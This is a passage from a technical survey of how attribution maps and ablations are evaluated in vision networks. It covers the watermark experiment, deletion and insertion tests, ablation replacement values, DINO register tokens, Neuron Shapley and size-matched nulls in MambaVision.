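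Chen and colleagues disagree for most applications, arguing that the goal is usually to explain the model itself. An engineer deciding whether to switch off the second instrument needs to know that x₂ matters, because without it accuracy falls from 100% to 84%. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), however, estimates attributions from data and predictions without access to the model, so its explanations can only be true to the data.

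Requiring each feature to be associated with the target also excludes features that matter only jointly, like two coins whose XOR is the target. Martin and Haufe accept that testing features one at a time is not enough. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives a harder case with three observed coins and a hidden fourth, which determines whether the target is x₁ XOR x₂ or x₁ XOR x₃. None of the observed coins is individually associated with the target, yet a model can be right 75% of the time by computing either XOR. Two equally accurate models may therefore use different features.

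The two sides can't disagree about a model that makes the best possible prediction if its features are statistically independent and that prediction is additive. In that case E[y | x] = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …, and averaging over all the features except xⱼ gives

E[y | xⱼ] = gⱼ(xⱼ) + constant.

If features are independent and their effects are additive, any feature that changes the prediction is also associated with the target. The suppressor example violates independence, and XOR violates additivity. Photographs usually violate both, so a user has to decide whether to measure a feature's effect on the prediction or its association with the target.

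### The watermark experiment

In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that layer-wise relevance propagation had highlighted a photographer's watermark in a network that distinguished horses from cars. The watermark was more common in one class, so the map seemed to have exposed a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this interpretation in *Feature salience* by varying what the watermark meant in training. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and added a translucent watermark in a fixed place near the top:

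- In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced set, half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the class but could act as a suppressor.
- In the third set, no image had it.

They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each set, with five random starts for each of five data splits. The next table shows the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher dog score than a random cat photograph.

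| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded images had learned to rely on the watermark, since their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped indicating the class. The networks trained on balanced images did about equally well on all three test sets.

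Clark and colleagues then made two versions of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed

relative importance = average score of a watermark pixel / average score of a pixel in the whole image.

This ratio was about 1 for images without the watermark and about 2 for images with it, whatever the training set. If attribution scores reflected what the networks had learned, it should have been much higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains (R²). Deconvolution is a modified gradient map, Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values with gradients, and the last two rows show variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

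| Method | Watermark present or absent | Training: confounded or balanced | Training: all three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 15% |

The difference between the confounded and balanced networks was in the expected direction for every method, but tiny. The last column is larger because the watermark scored highest in the networks trained without watermarks. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, also produced maps in which the watermark stood out.

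Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly follow how much a structure stands out in the test image. They reversed the color encoding, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark, and retrained the networks, which performed about as well as before. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three training sets. The baseline probably explains this, because these methods tend to give little importance to pixels close to it. The default baseline of zero is black in the original encoding, far from the bright watermark, but white and close to the watermark after the reversal. A different baseline might have changed the results for these methods.

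A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with half of the animals darkened and half of the vehicles brightened so that brightness became a shortcut. The performance of networks trained on these images fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer indicated the class. Four of the methods gave the lightness channel a larger share of the score on brighter test images, regardless of training. Deconvolution did better, because its lightness scores rose on altered images only in the networks that had learned the shortcut.

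Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score, which discards the direction of the effect. The watermark should push a confounded network's output toward "dog" but should not push a balanced network's output toward either class, so signed scores might have separated the two kinds of network better. The experiment also used only one small architecture, with three convolutional layers, and ran all the methods with default settings.

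A high score may also correctly measure how strongly a network responds to the watermark. The networks trained without watermarks did worse on test images that had them (0.85 and 0.87, compared with 0.90), so the watermark evidently affected their output. The study compares the scores with the training sets, not with the size of this effect. It therefore gives strong evidence that a highlighted watermark need not have been informative in training, but weaker evidence that the scores ignore the model. Someone who suspects a shortcut can run the network with and without the watermark, which is the kind of direct query that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

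*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tests another kind of attribution, which traces a prediction back to parts of the training images. Its scores did change with the training data. When a patch appeared on a larger share of the training images in one class, the patch received a larger share of the score.

### Common tests and their assumptions

Developers usually support an attribution method with tests that don't require knowing the right answer. In the most common ones, deletion and insertion, an attribution map ranks the pixels and the tester replaces them step by step with a reference such as black. Let p be the predicted probability of the original class. Then

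deletion = average over q of p(image with the top fraction q of pixels replaced),

insertion = average over q of p(image with the bottom fraction q of pixels replaced).

A good map should have a low deletion score, since removing its top pixels destroys the prediction early, and a high insertion score, since its top pixels are enough to restore it. Both tests assume that the network treats replaced pixels as missing, which is often false if it wasn't trained on such images. A map that gives the suppressor x₂ a high score also passes, because removing x₂ from the linear model increases its error. Haufe and colleagues object that removal tests therefore can't show whether a method is suitable for finding informative features.

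Remove and retrain (ROAR) avoids testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. The tester removes the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. However, the new network can learn to use features that the original ignored. If two regions carry the same information and the original network used only one, removing that region doesn't reduce the new network's accuracy, so a correct map fails the test. The shape of the gaps can also reveal the class, as probably happened when Covert and colleagues retrained their classifier. Suppressors such as x₂ still pass the test, because a model retrained without x₂ reaches only 84% accuracy.

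The randomization test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, often one layer after another, and checks whether the map changes. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network has learned. The edge-detection filter fails this test by definition. Passing shows only that the weights affect the map in some way. The watermark experiment is a stricter test because it compares networks that have all learned the task but for which the watermark meant different things.

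Other researchers create datasets in which they know which features are important. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that a definition of importance based on the data can also be used to make such datasets. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modify existing datasets so that the important features are known. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) compares pairs of models in which a feature is known to matter more to one model than to the other, and finds that some methods are more likely than others to highlight unimportant features.

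A network may not use every informative feature in its data. In a test in *AttributionLab* (2023), a network reached 100% accuracy using planted features in the corner of the image and ignored the ones in the center. An attribution map that correctly left out the center would have been marked wrong if scored against all the planted features. *AttributionLab* therefore specifies both the network and the data by hand. Clark and colleagues add that planted features often stand out visually, which would make methods that favor conspicuous structures look better than they are.

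### Correlated inputs and networks that disagree

A known-answer study from geoscience measured what correlated inputs do to attributions. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, generated artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 460 ocean cells, using correlations estimated from real data. The target was an additive function,

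F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₆₀(x₄₆₀),

where each C is a different piecewise linear function. The correct attribution for cell i is then Cᵢ(xᵢ). They created nine datasets with increasingly strong correlations between cells, and trained ten fully connected networks on each, with four sizes of training set from 1,000 to a million maps. That made 360 networks.

Agreement here is the correlation between a network's attribution map and the correct one. With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlations between cells did not lower the average agreement, and at first raised it, probably because the task became easier. But agreement also varied much more, so that some maps were nearly right and others badly wrong. With a million training maps, agreement was high at every level of correlation between cells. Gradient × input and SHAP gave similar results.

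The maps could be wrong because the attribution methods fail on correlated inputs, or because the networks have learned different functions. The second can easily happen. Suppose the target is x₁, and x₂ has the same variance and a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. A network that outputs x₂ still explains 98% of the target's variance, but a correct attribution for that network assigns x₁ a score of zero.

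Krell and colleagues conclude that different learned functions explain most of the spread, and give two reasons. When they replaced random groups of 50 cells with zeros, the summed attributions predicted the change in output about as well with strongly correlated inputs as with weakly correlated ones. When they treated blocks of cells as single features, the blocks' SHAP scores nearly equaled the sums of their individual cells' scores.

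The second reason is weaker than it looks, because this check could hardly have failed. The networks were approximating an additive function, and for an additive model, a block's marginal Shapley value always equals the sum of its cells' values, however strong the correlations are. Krell and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the additive target and the architecture, and that convolutional networks might behave differently. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found large differences between block scores and single-cell scores in a convolutional network for predicting fog.

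Scores for blocks of 2 × 2 cells agreed much better with the correct answer than scores for single cells, because the networks often divided credit differently among neighboring cells. The ten networks' maps were also closer to the correct map when they agreed more with each other. A user who doesn't know the correct answer can therefore train several networks and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that the maps are right, since networks trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut.

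### Overlap with the heart

In medicine, researchers often judge an attribution map by whether it highlights the anatomy an expert would look at. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) examines what this overlap reveals about the model. Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat, and the models estimate it from ultrasound videos. Han and Kim compared a convolutional network with a video transformer. For each, they calculated how much of the highlighted area lay inside an expert's outline of the ventricle, then divided this by the overlap for random maps.

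They then measured directly whether each model used the ventricle. They filled it with pixels drawn from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, which kept the brightness similar but destroyed the structure. As a control, they did the same to a region of equal area outside the ventricle. A model's dependence on the ventricle in a given video is

u = |change from replacing the ventricle| − |change from replacing the control region|.

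| | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, relative to random maps | 3.55 | 4.20 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Videos where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted area outside it affected the prediction | 62% | 13% |
| Overlap in those videos, relative to random maps | 3.39 | 2.42 |
| Chance that a video with high u has more overlap than one with low u | 0.52 | 0.67 |

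Han and Kim emphasize that the models differ by 18% in overlap and by a factor of three in dependence. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because overlap reaches its maximum when the whole highlighted area lies in the ventricle, while the effect ratio has no maximum. The last two rows are more convincing. The transformer's maps highlighted the ventricle almost as much in videos where replacing it made no difference as in videos where it did, and the overlap in a particular video predicted no better than chance whether the transformer had used the ventricle there.

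The researchers used Grad-CAM for the convolutional network and an attribution method based on attention and gradients for the transformer, so differences in overlap may come from the methods as well as the models. The replacement also tests only for dependence on the ventricle's structure, so a model that relied on its position or brightness would appear not to use the ventricle.

The answer also depended on how many frames Han and Kim altered. When they replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames, the effect on the transformer was 2.0 times that of the control. When they replaced it in only the two frames where experts had outlined it, the ratio was 0.95, which on its own would suggest that the model doesn't use the ventricle at all. In that test, the other 30 frames evidently supplied the missing information, as one headlight does for the other under the "either" rule.

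Han and Kim criticize deletion and insertion tests for assuming that the ranking they evaluate is meaningful. This criticism is too strong, since a meaningless ranking would do no better than a random one. But these tests only remove regions in the map's own order, whereas replacing the ventricle tests a region that an expert chose without seeing the map.

### Masks that restore the output by another route

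A map can also score well on insertion because its pixels produce the right output through the wrong internal pathway. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) call this pathway rerouting and demonstrate it by optimizing masks directly for the insertion score. Each mask keeps a given fraction of the image, the smaller masks lie inside the larger ones, and the attribution map is the average of all the masks.

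To check whether the masked images activate the same internal features as the original, they worked with the channels of the last convolutional block:

1. On the complete image, they set channels to zero one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had fallen by half.
2. They repeated the insertion test with these channels held at zero.
3. They calculated ρ, the insertion score with the channels removed divided by the ordinary insertion score.

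If a map restores the prediction through the original features, removing those features should greatly reduce the map's score, so ρ should be low. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks optimized for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.43 |
| Optimized masks, strict constraint | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.42 |
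| Optimized masks, looser constraint | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.46 |

The optimized masks had by far the best insertion score, but they kept 82% of it after Zhang and McMillan removed the channels that had supported the original prediction. Removing the same number of random channels left more than 99% of the score for every method, so the drop for the other maps reflects which channels were removed. When the optimization started from a black image instead of a photograph, it still produced the requested class for 97% of targets on ResNet-50. The shapes of the masks had evidently created patterns that the network recognized.

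The stricter constrained version blocks any optimization step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The looser one only prevents inactive units from becoming active. Both still scored higher than Grad-CAM on insertion, and the success rate from a black image fell to 0.1%.

Rerouting is mainly a risk for methods that optimize the insertion score or something close to it. The eight standard methods in the main comparison had ρ between 0.38 and 0.46 on ResNet-50. The optimized masks also had the worst deletion score of all the maps, so a researcher who reported both scores would have had a warning.

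Like the original prediction, ρ depends on choices about what to remove. Zhang and McMillan set channels to zero in one block, which may create activations that the network never produces on real images. They also give no threshold above which a map counts as rerouted. On a vision transformer, where they masked patch tokens instead of channels, the optimized masks scored 0.45 and two standard methods scored slightly higher. The black-image test still exposed the masks there, with a success rate of 99.5%.

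## Ablating single units and tokens

Zhang and McMillan's test for rerouting worked by setting channels inside the network to zero. Researchers call this kind of intervention an ablation, and they use it to measure how much a network depends on one of its internal components. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a component, such as a neuron, a channel of a convolutional layer or a token of a transformer.
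2. Choose a value to put in place of its activation.
3. Run the network again with the replacement. Later layers recompute their activations, but all the weights stay the same.
4. Compare the loss with that of the intact network:

importance = E[loss with the component replaced] − E[loss of the intact network].

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the loss against the intact network's own predictions, while many other researchers measure it against the correct labels. Importance can be negative when measured against the labels, because some components make a network less accurate.

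### Class selectivity and the 2018 dispute

Many units respond mostly to one class of image, and it is tempting to assume that these units do most of the work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on zebras and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit that responds equally to all classes has a selectivity of 0.

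Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. They warned that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

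Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. For example, they removed a unit that responds to beds from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms.

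The test set has the same number of images for every class, so the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the 365 class drops. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Small gains in unrelated classes can make the overall drop even smaller. For more than half of the units in that layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, yet ablating any single unit in the three plotted layers lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

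The largest of 365 drops will look big next to the average for almost any intervention. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, as in *Network Dissection*, and set one of the rotated coordinates to zero. The largest class drops were smaller for these random directions than for real units, so the specialization belongs to the units.

It is less clear whether selectivity predicts the damage to individual classes. Zhou and colleagues reported that more selective units caused larger drops in their most affected class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) replied in their review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, that this correlation has a magnitude of only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many others were unimportant. Selectivity is more useful for predicting which class a unit affects. In networks it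 had not been trained on, a simple classifier that used each unit's selectivity for the 365 classes correctly identified the most damaged class for 38% of units.

### Later evidence on selectivity

Part of the disagreement came from analyzing all layers together. Deeper layers contain more selective units, but removing units from early layers does more damage. Selective units can therefore look unimportant across the whole network even if they are more important within each layer. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018), Amjad, Liu and Geiger found this pattern, an instance of Simpson's paradox, in small fully connected ReLU networks. They removed units cumulatively in order of selectivity, because removing a single unit often has no effect when others carry the same information. Cumulative removal may be why they found a relationship between selectivity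 and importance within layers where Morcos and colleagues had not.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, confirmed the class-specific damage in VGG-16. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt accuracy on a given class. For "ski resort", the top four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When all four were removed, the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar result for an audio model, in which zeroing neurons specific to certain music genres hurt classification more than zeroing random neurons.

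Ablation can't show whether a network had to develop selective units, because it damages a network that has already learned to use them. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) instead added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalizes selectivity. Penalizing it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet by more than 2%. On CIFAR-10, reducing a ResNet-20's average selectivity to nearly zero lowered its accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. Selective units are not strictly necessary for classifying images, but a network that has developed them may still depend on them.

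The most recent evidence comes from *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026), which studies a vision transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images. Speckle, the grainy noise in such images, makes the reconstructions worse, and 36 neurons respond selectively to it. The researchers replaced these neurons' activations with those they would have had on a noise-free image, rather than removing the neurons, and the reconstructions got slightly worse. Doing the same to 64 other neurons, chosen by the gradient of the reconstruction score, recovered 44.1% of the quality lost to speckle on new scenes. Almost all of that gain (96.5%) remained when the speckle-selective neurons kept their noisy values.

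Both sides of the 2018 dispute were right about what they measured. A unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but a single unit can still matter a lot to a few classes. To find out whether a network uses a particular unit, researchers have to intervene on it and measure the effect on each class separately.

### Choosing the replacement value

An ablation also depends on what replaces the activation. Researchers commonly use five replacements.

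| Replacement | What it keeps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Zero may be far from any value the component normally has |
| Mean over many images | The average level | The mean may be a value that never occurs |
| Matched noise | The mean and variance of each number | It loses the relations between the numbers |
| Another image's activation | A value the component really produced | It may conflict with the rest of the network's activations |
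| Optimized constant | Whatever value keeps the loss lowest | It takes extra training and is fitted to one dataset |

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion, the only one an importance score should measure, removes information about the image that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, so the network treats the image as a different one or receives a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

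Suppose that unit a always has the value 5, and unit b varies between 0 and 1 with the content of the image. The next layer computes ReLU(a + b − 5), which equals b. Unit a carries no information about the image, but if we set it to zero, the result is ReLU(b − 5), which is zero for every image, so a appears to be essential. If we instead set a to its mean, which is 5, the result is still b.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few very large activations in a CLIP vision transformer that stay nearly the same from image to image. Setting the two largest to zero significantly reduced ImageNet accuracy, whereas setting them to their means had a negligible effect.

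Morcos and colleagues found that in their CIFAR-10 networks, setting units to their means did more damage than setting them to zero. One likely reason is that ReLU units are often inactive. If a unit is 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest, zero is its most common value, and its mean of 1 never occurs. Amjad and colleagues saw the opposite in a few of their networks, where setting units to their means did slightly less damage.

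Using an activation from another image avoids giving the component an impossible value. But like the marginal expectation, that activation can conflict with the ones left unchanged unless the components are statistically independent. Singh and Krishna gave their 64 neurons noise-free activations from either the correct scene or a different one, scaled so that both interventions changed the network by the same amount. Activations from the correct scene recovered 44.4% of the quality lost to noise, while those from a different scene made the reconstructions worse than the noise alone had (−20.2%).

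Li and Janson propose using the constant a* that minimizes the average loss. No replacement chosen without regard to the image can do better, because the average loss for a random replacement is an average of the losses for particular constants, and so can't be lower than the loss for the best one. Any additional loss from using zeros, means or activations from other images must therefore come from spoofing. In the language model GPT-2, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, replacing the typical component with a* caused only 11% of the loss from zeroing it, 33% of the loss from using its mean and 18% of the loss from using its activation on another input. These ratios may differ for vision networks. Even a* may spoof a little, if every possible value of the component gives later layers some information about the image.

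### Register tokens in DINOv2 and DINOv3

The clearest demonstration in vision comes from register tokens, which are extra tokens that belong to no image patch. Large vision transformers tend to store information about the whole image in a few patch tokens, whose activations become unusually large and distort maps of the image. Darcet and colleagues added registers so that the network could store this information elsewhere. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes them as placeholders that let the network compute internally without altering the image tokens.

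Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, asked whether the network needs what is in the registers. They used a version of DINOv2 with four registers and its successor DINOv3, which also has four. After every block of the network, they replaced the registers' activations in one of four ways:

- zeros;
- the average activation of that register in that layer, taken over 5,000 images;
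- random noise with the same mean and variance;
- the activations of the same registers on other images, shuffled separately in each layer.

The networks stayed frozen, and linear classifiers used their final activations to identify the object in an image or label each patch for segmentation. The table shows results for the smaller version of each model. Patch similarity is the cosine similarity between the patch tokens with and without the replacement.

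| Registers | Classification, DINOv2 | Classification, DINOv3 | Segmentation, DINOv2 | Segmentation, DINOv3 | Patch similarity, DINOv2 | Patch similarity, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3% | 62.0% | 71.3% | 78.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% | 61.7% | 47.6% | 0.605 | 0.584 |
| Means | 67.0% | 62.1% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 0.959 | 0.999 |
| Matched noise | 67.0% | 62.0% | 71.5% | 78.6% | 0.955 | 0.998 |
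| Other images | 67.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 78.6% | 0.952 | 0.998 |

Zeroing the registers lowered DINOv3's classification accuracy by 36.6 points and its segmentation score by 30.9 points. With the other three replacements, performance stayed within about one point of the unchanged network's on both tasks and on a third, matching patches between two images. The larger versions of both models showed the same pattern. A researcher who tried only zeros would have concluded that the registers hold indispensable information about each image.

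The damage from zeros probably spreads through attention. Each token distributes a fixed total of attention among all the tokens. In the last layer of DINOv3, the class token gives 29% of its attention to the four registers. Zeroing the registers changes how much attention they receive, which changes the other tokens' shares and the input to every later layer. Parodi and colleagues measured how far the attention patterns moved from those of the unchanged network, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical patterns. The divergence grew from layer to layer and reached 0.177 in the last layer of DINOv3 with zeros, compared with 0.001 with means.

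As a control, zeroing four random patch tokens lowered the smaller models' scores by at most about one point, so a few zero vectors do not always disrupt the network. But the comparison is uneven, because four average patches among DINOv3's 196 receive at most about 1.4% of the class token's attention in the last layer, far less than the registers do.

The three harmless replacements also partly overlap as tests. If a register's activation hardly varies between images, its mean, matched noise and another image's activation are all nearly the same as the original. The patch similarities of 0.998 and 0.999 suggest that this is roughly true of DINOv3. The result for DINOv2 is stronger, because the replacements changed its patch tokens more and performance still held up. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* had already reported that fixing all of DINOv2's registers to their means changed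 ImageNet accuracy by no more than 0.2 points in four model sizes. It attributes this to registers acting as learned constants, like unit a in the example.

Parodi and colleagues found that replacing the class token with its mean reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. They take this as evidence that the class token, unlike the registers, holds information specific to each image. It surely does, but this test could only have produced chance accuracy. They also replaced the class token in the last block, which the classifier uses as its input, so the classifier received the same input for every image.

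Zeroing the class token lowered segmentation scores by 37.1 points in a DINOv2 model without registers and by less than one point in the models with them. Parodi and colleagues conclude that registers keep the patch tokens from depending on the class token. But by their own argument, part of the 37.1-point drop could come from the zero vectors rather than from the missing information.

The experiments also don't show whether registers hold useful information in fine-tuned models, in few-shot learning or in image generation. Fine-tuning, for example, could teach a network to use registers differently. Because the researchers changed the registers in every layer at once, they could also have missed a dependence that appears only when a single layer is changed. Individual registers did contain information about the class of the image, but it evidently isn't necessary for the frozen models to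 do these tasks, perhaps because the class token contains it too.

### Neuron Shapley

Even with a better replacement value, ablation can miss the importance of redundant channels. If either of two channels is enough for a prediction, removing only one has no effect, as with the two headlights under the "either" rule. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) therefore applies Shapley values to the channels of a convolutional network, which it calls filters. In the Shapley formula, v(S) is the network's performance when only the filters in S work normally and all others are fixed at their mean outputs.

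Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier they studied, has 17,216 filters, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the scores from random orders, removing one filter at a time. Two shortcuts reduce the work:

- They stop following an order once accuracy falls below 20%, and count the remaining filters' contributions as zero. Removing about 10% of the filters at random is enough to ruin the network, so this skips most of the runs.
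- They keep a confidence interval for every score and continue sampling only those filters that might or might not belong to the top 100.

The first shortcut changes what the scores mean, because nearly all the measured contributions come from networks that still have about 90% of their filters. When a group of filters can replace each other, the scores will reflect the group's importance only if most of its filters happen to be among the first tenth removed in an order.

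Even so, the scores identified a small set of critical filters. Removing the top 10 lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Many of the critical filters were in early layers, which fits Morcos and colleagues' finding that damage there is worse.

The scores can also be calculated for a single class. Removing the top 10 filters for "carousel" left 20% accuracy on that class, compared with 64% after removing the filters chosen by Neuron Conductance, a method based on Integrated Gradients. The test used only 25 images per class, so the model classified 5 and 16 images correctly, respectively.

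Any other measure of performance can replace accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou took a network that classifies faces by gender and scored each filter by its contribution to accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and skin color. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9% on images not used for the scoring, with only a small loss on the original data. They also looked for filters exploited by adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to cause a wrong prediction. Removing 16 filters cut the success rate of one attack from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on normal images from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knows which filters are missing can still design a new attack.

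Training can make a network less dependent on particular filters, but some dependence remains. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second face classifier with dropout, which switches off a random half of the filters at each training step to encourage them to work independently. More of this classifier's filters had scores close to zero, and it was less affected by the removal of its best filters, though removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

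Scoring the filters of Inception-v3 this way took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each, compared with 19 hours for Neuron Conductance. Ghorbani and Zou put their method's total at about 45 million runs of the network. However, the 3,000 orders they report, most with fewer than 1,500 removals, would come to about 4.5 million runs, each on a batch of 128 images. Removing each filter once would take 17,216 such runs, but would miss every filter that has a substitute.

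## Ablating several components together

Researchers also remove several components at once to find ones that have substitutes. If the components contributed independently, performance would fall by the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. It often falls by much more.

### Redundancy and compensation

One reason is redundancy, as in the detector that needs only one of two headlights. Another is compensation, where a later component changes its output when an earlier one is removed. Suppose component a has activation 1. In a redundant network, b is also 1 and the output is min(1, a + b). In a compensating network, a later component computes b = ReLU(1 − a) and the output is a + b.

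| | Intact output | Without a | Without b | Without both | b when a is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | stays at 1 |
| Compensation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | rises from 0 to 1 |

The two networks give the same output after every ablation. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to record b's activation while a is missing.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) looked for redundancy in a small network that classified handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Removing one of the 20 units in its first layer lowered accuracy by up to 44.5 percentage points, but for four of the units the effect was small. Removing some pairs lowered accuracy by more than the sum of the two units' separate effects. For one pair, the network still recognized more than half of the 6s with either unit missing, but misread them with both missing.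 Meyes and colleagues took this as evidence that the units stored the same features redundantly.

However, ablating two components together can lower accuracy by more than the sum of the separate drops, even without redundancy or compensation. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 points and each ablation always lowers that lead by 2. The effects on the score are additive, but the prediction stays correct after either ablation alone and becomes wrong after both. Any two disturbances of that size would have the same effect, whatever the components had computed.

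Residual connections make single ablations even less informative. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted blocks from a trained image classifier that had 54 residual blocks. Most single deletions had no noticeable effect, whereas deleting any layer of a VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. As they deleted more blocks, the error rose smoothly. They compare the network to an ensemble of 2⁵⁴ paths, since data can go through each block or around it. Each deletion halves the number of paths. But the number of paths alone doesn't show that they are redundant, because some may matter far more than others.

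### Size-matched nulls

To separate the loss of information from the disturbance itself, an experimenter can compare an ablation with an equally large disturbance in the same place. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, construct such a control, the size-matched null, as follows:

1. They record a block's average output x̄ over 256 reference images.
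2. For each test image, they calculate what mean ablation would add to the residual stream, Δ = x̄ − x, where x is the block's normal output.
3. They shuffle the channels of Δ, using the same permutation for every image and token. For example, (3, 0, −4) might become (−4, 3, 0), which still has length 5 but points in another direction.
4. They add the shuffled Δ to the normal output and measure accuracy.
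5. They repeat this with ten permutations and average the results.

The content effect is then

C = accuracy under the null − accuracy under the real ablation.

A positive C means the real ablation does more damage than an equally large disturbance in the same place. The smallest MambaVision model loses 0.23 points when one of its blocks is ablated and 0.04 points under the null, so that block's C is +0.19.

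Shuffling can move large values into channels that are normally small, which may itself cause damage. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried a null that keeps each channel's magnitude but randomly flips signs. They point out that C measures the effect of direction, so it also counts directions to which later layers happen to be especially sensitive.

### Single blocks in MambaVision

MambaVision is an image classifier whose last two stages combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. A Mamba block processes the image tokens in order and keeps a running summary. Weights computed from the input control what enters the summary and what comes out. Kousar and Zia ablated the part of each block that mixes tokens and left its MLP in place. They tested three sizes of MambaVision and two transformers on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The transformers were DeiT-Small, which keeps the same resolution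 throughout, and Swin-T, which lowers the resolution in stages as MambaVision does.

In MambaVision-T, the smallest size, real and null damage were nearly equal. Averaged over its 12 blocks, C was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The interval lies well within the 0.10-point margin the researchers set before the main runs. The sign-flip null gave almost the same average.

An average near zero can hide large effects of opposite sign, so the results for individual blocks are more informative. The content share in the last column is roughly the size of the content effects relative to the damage:

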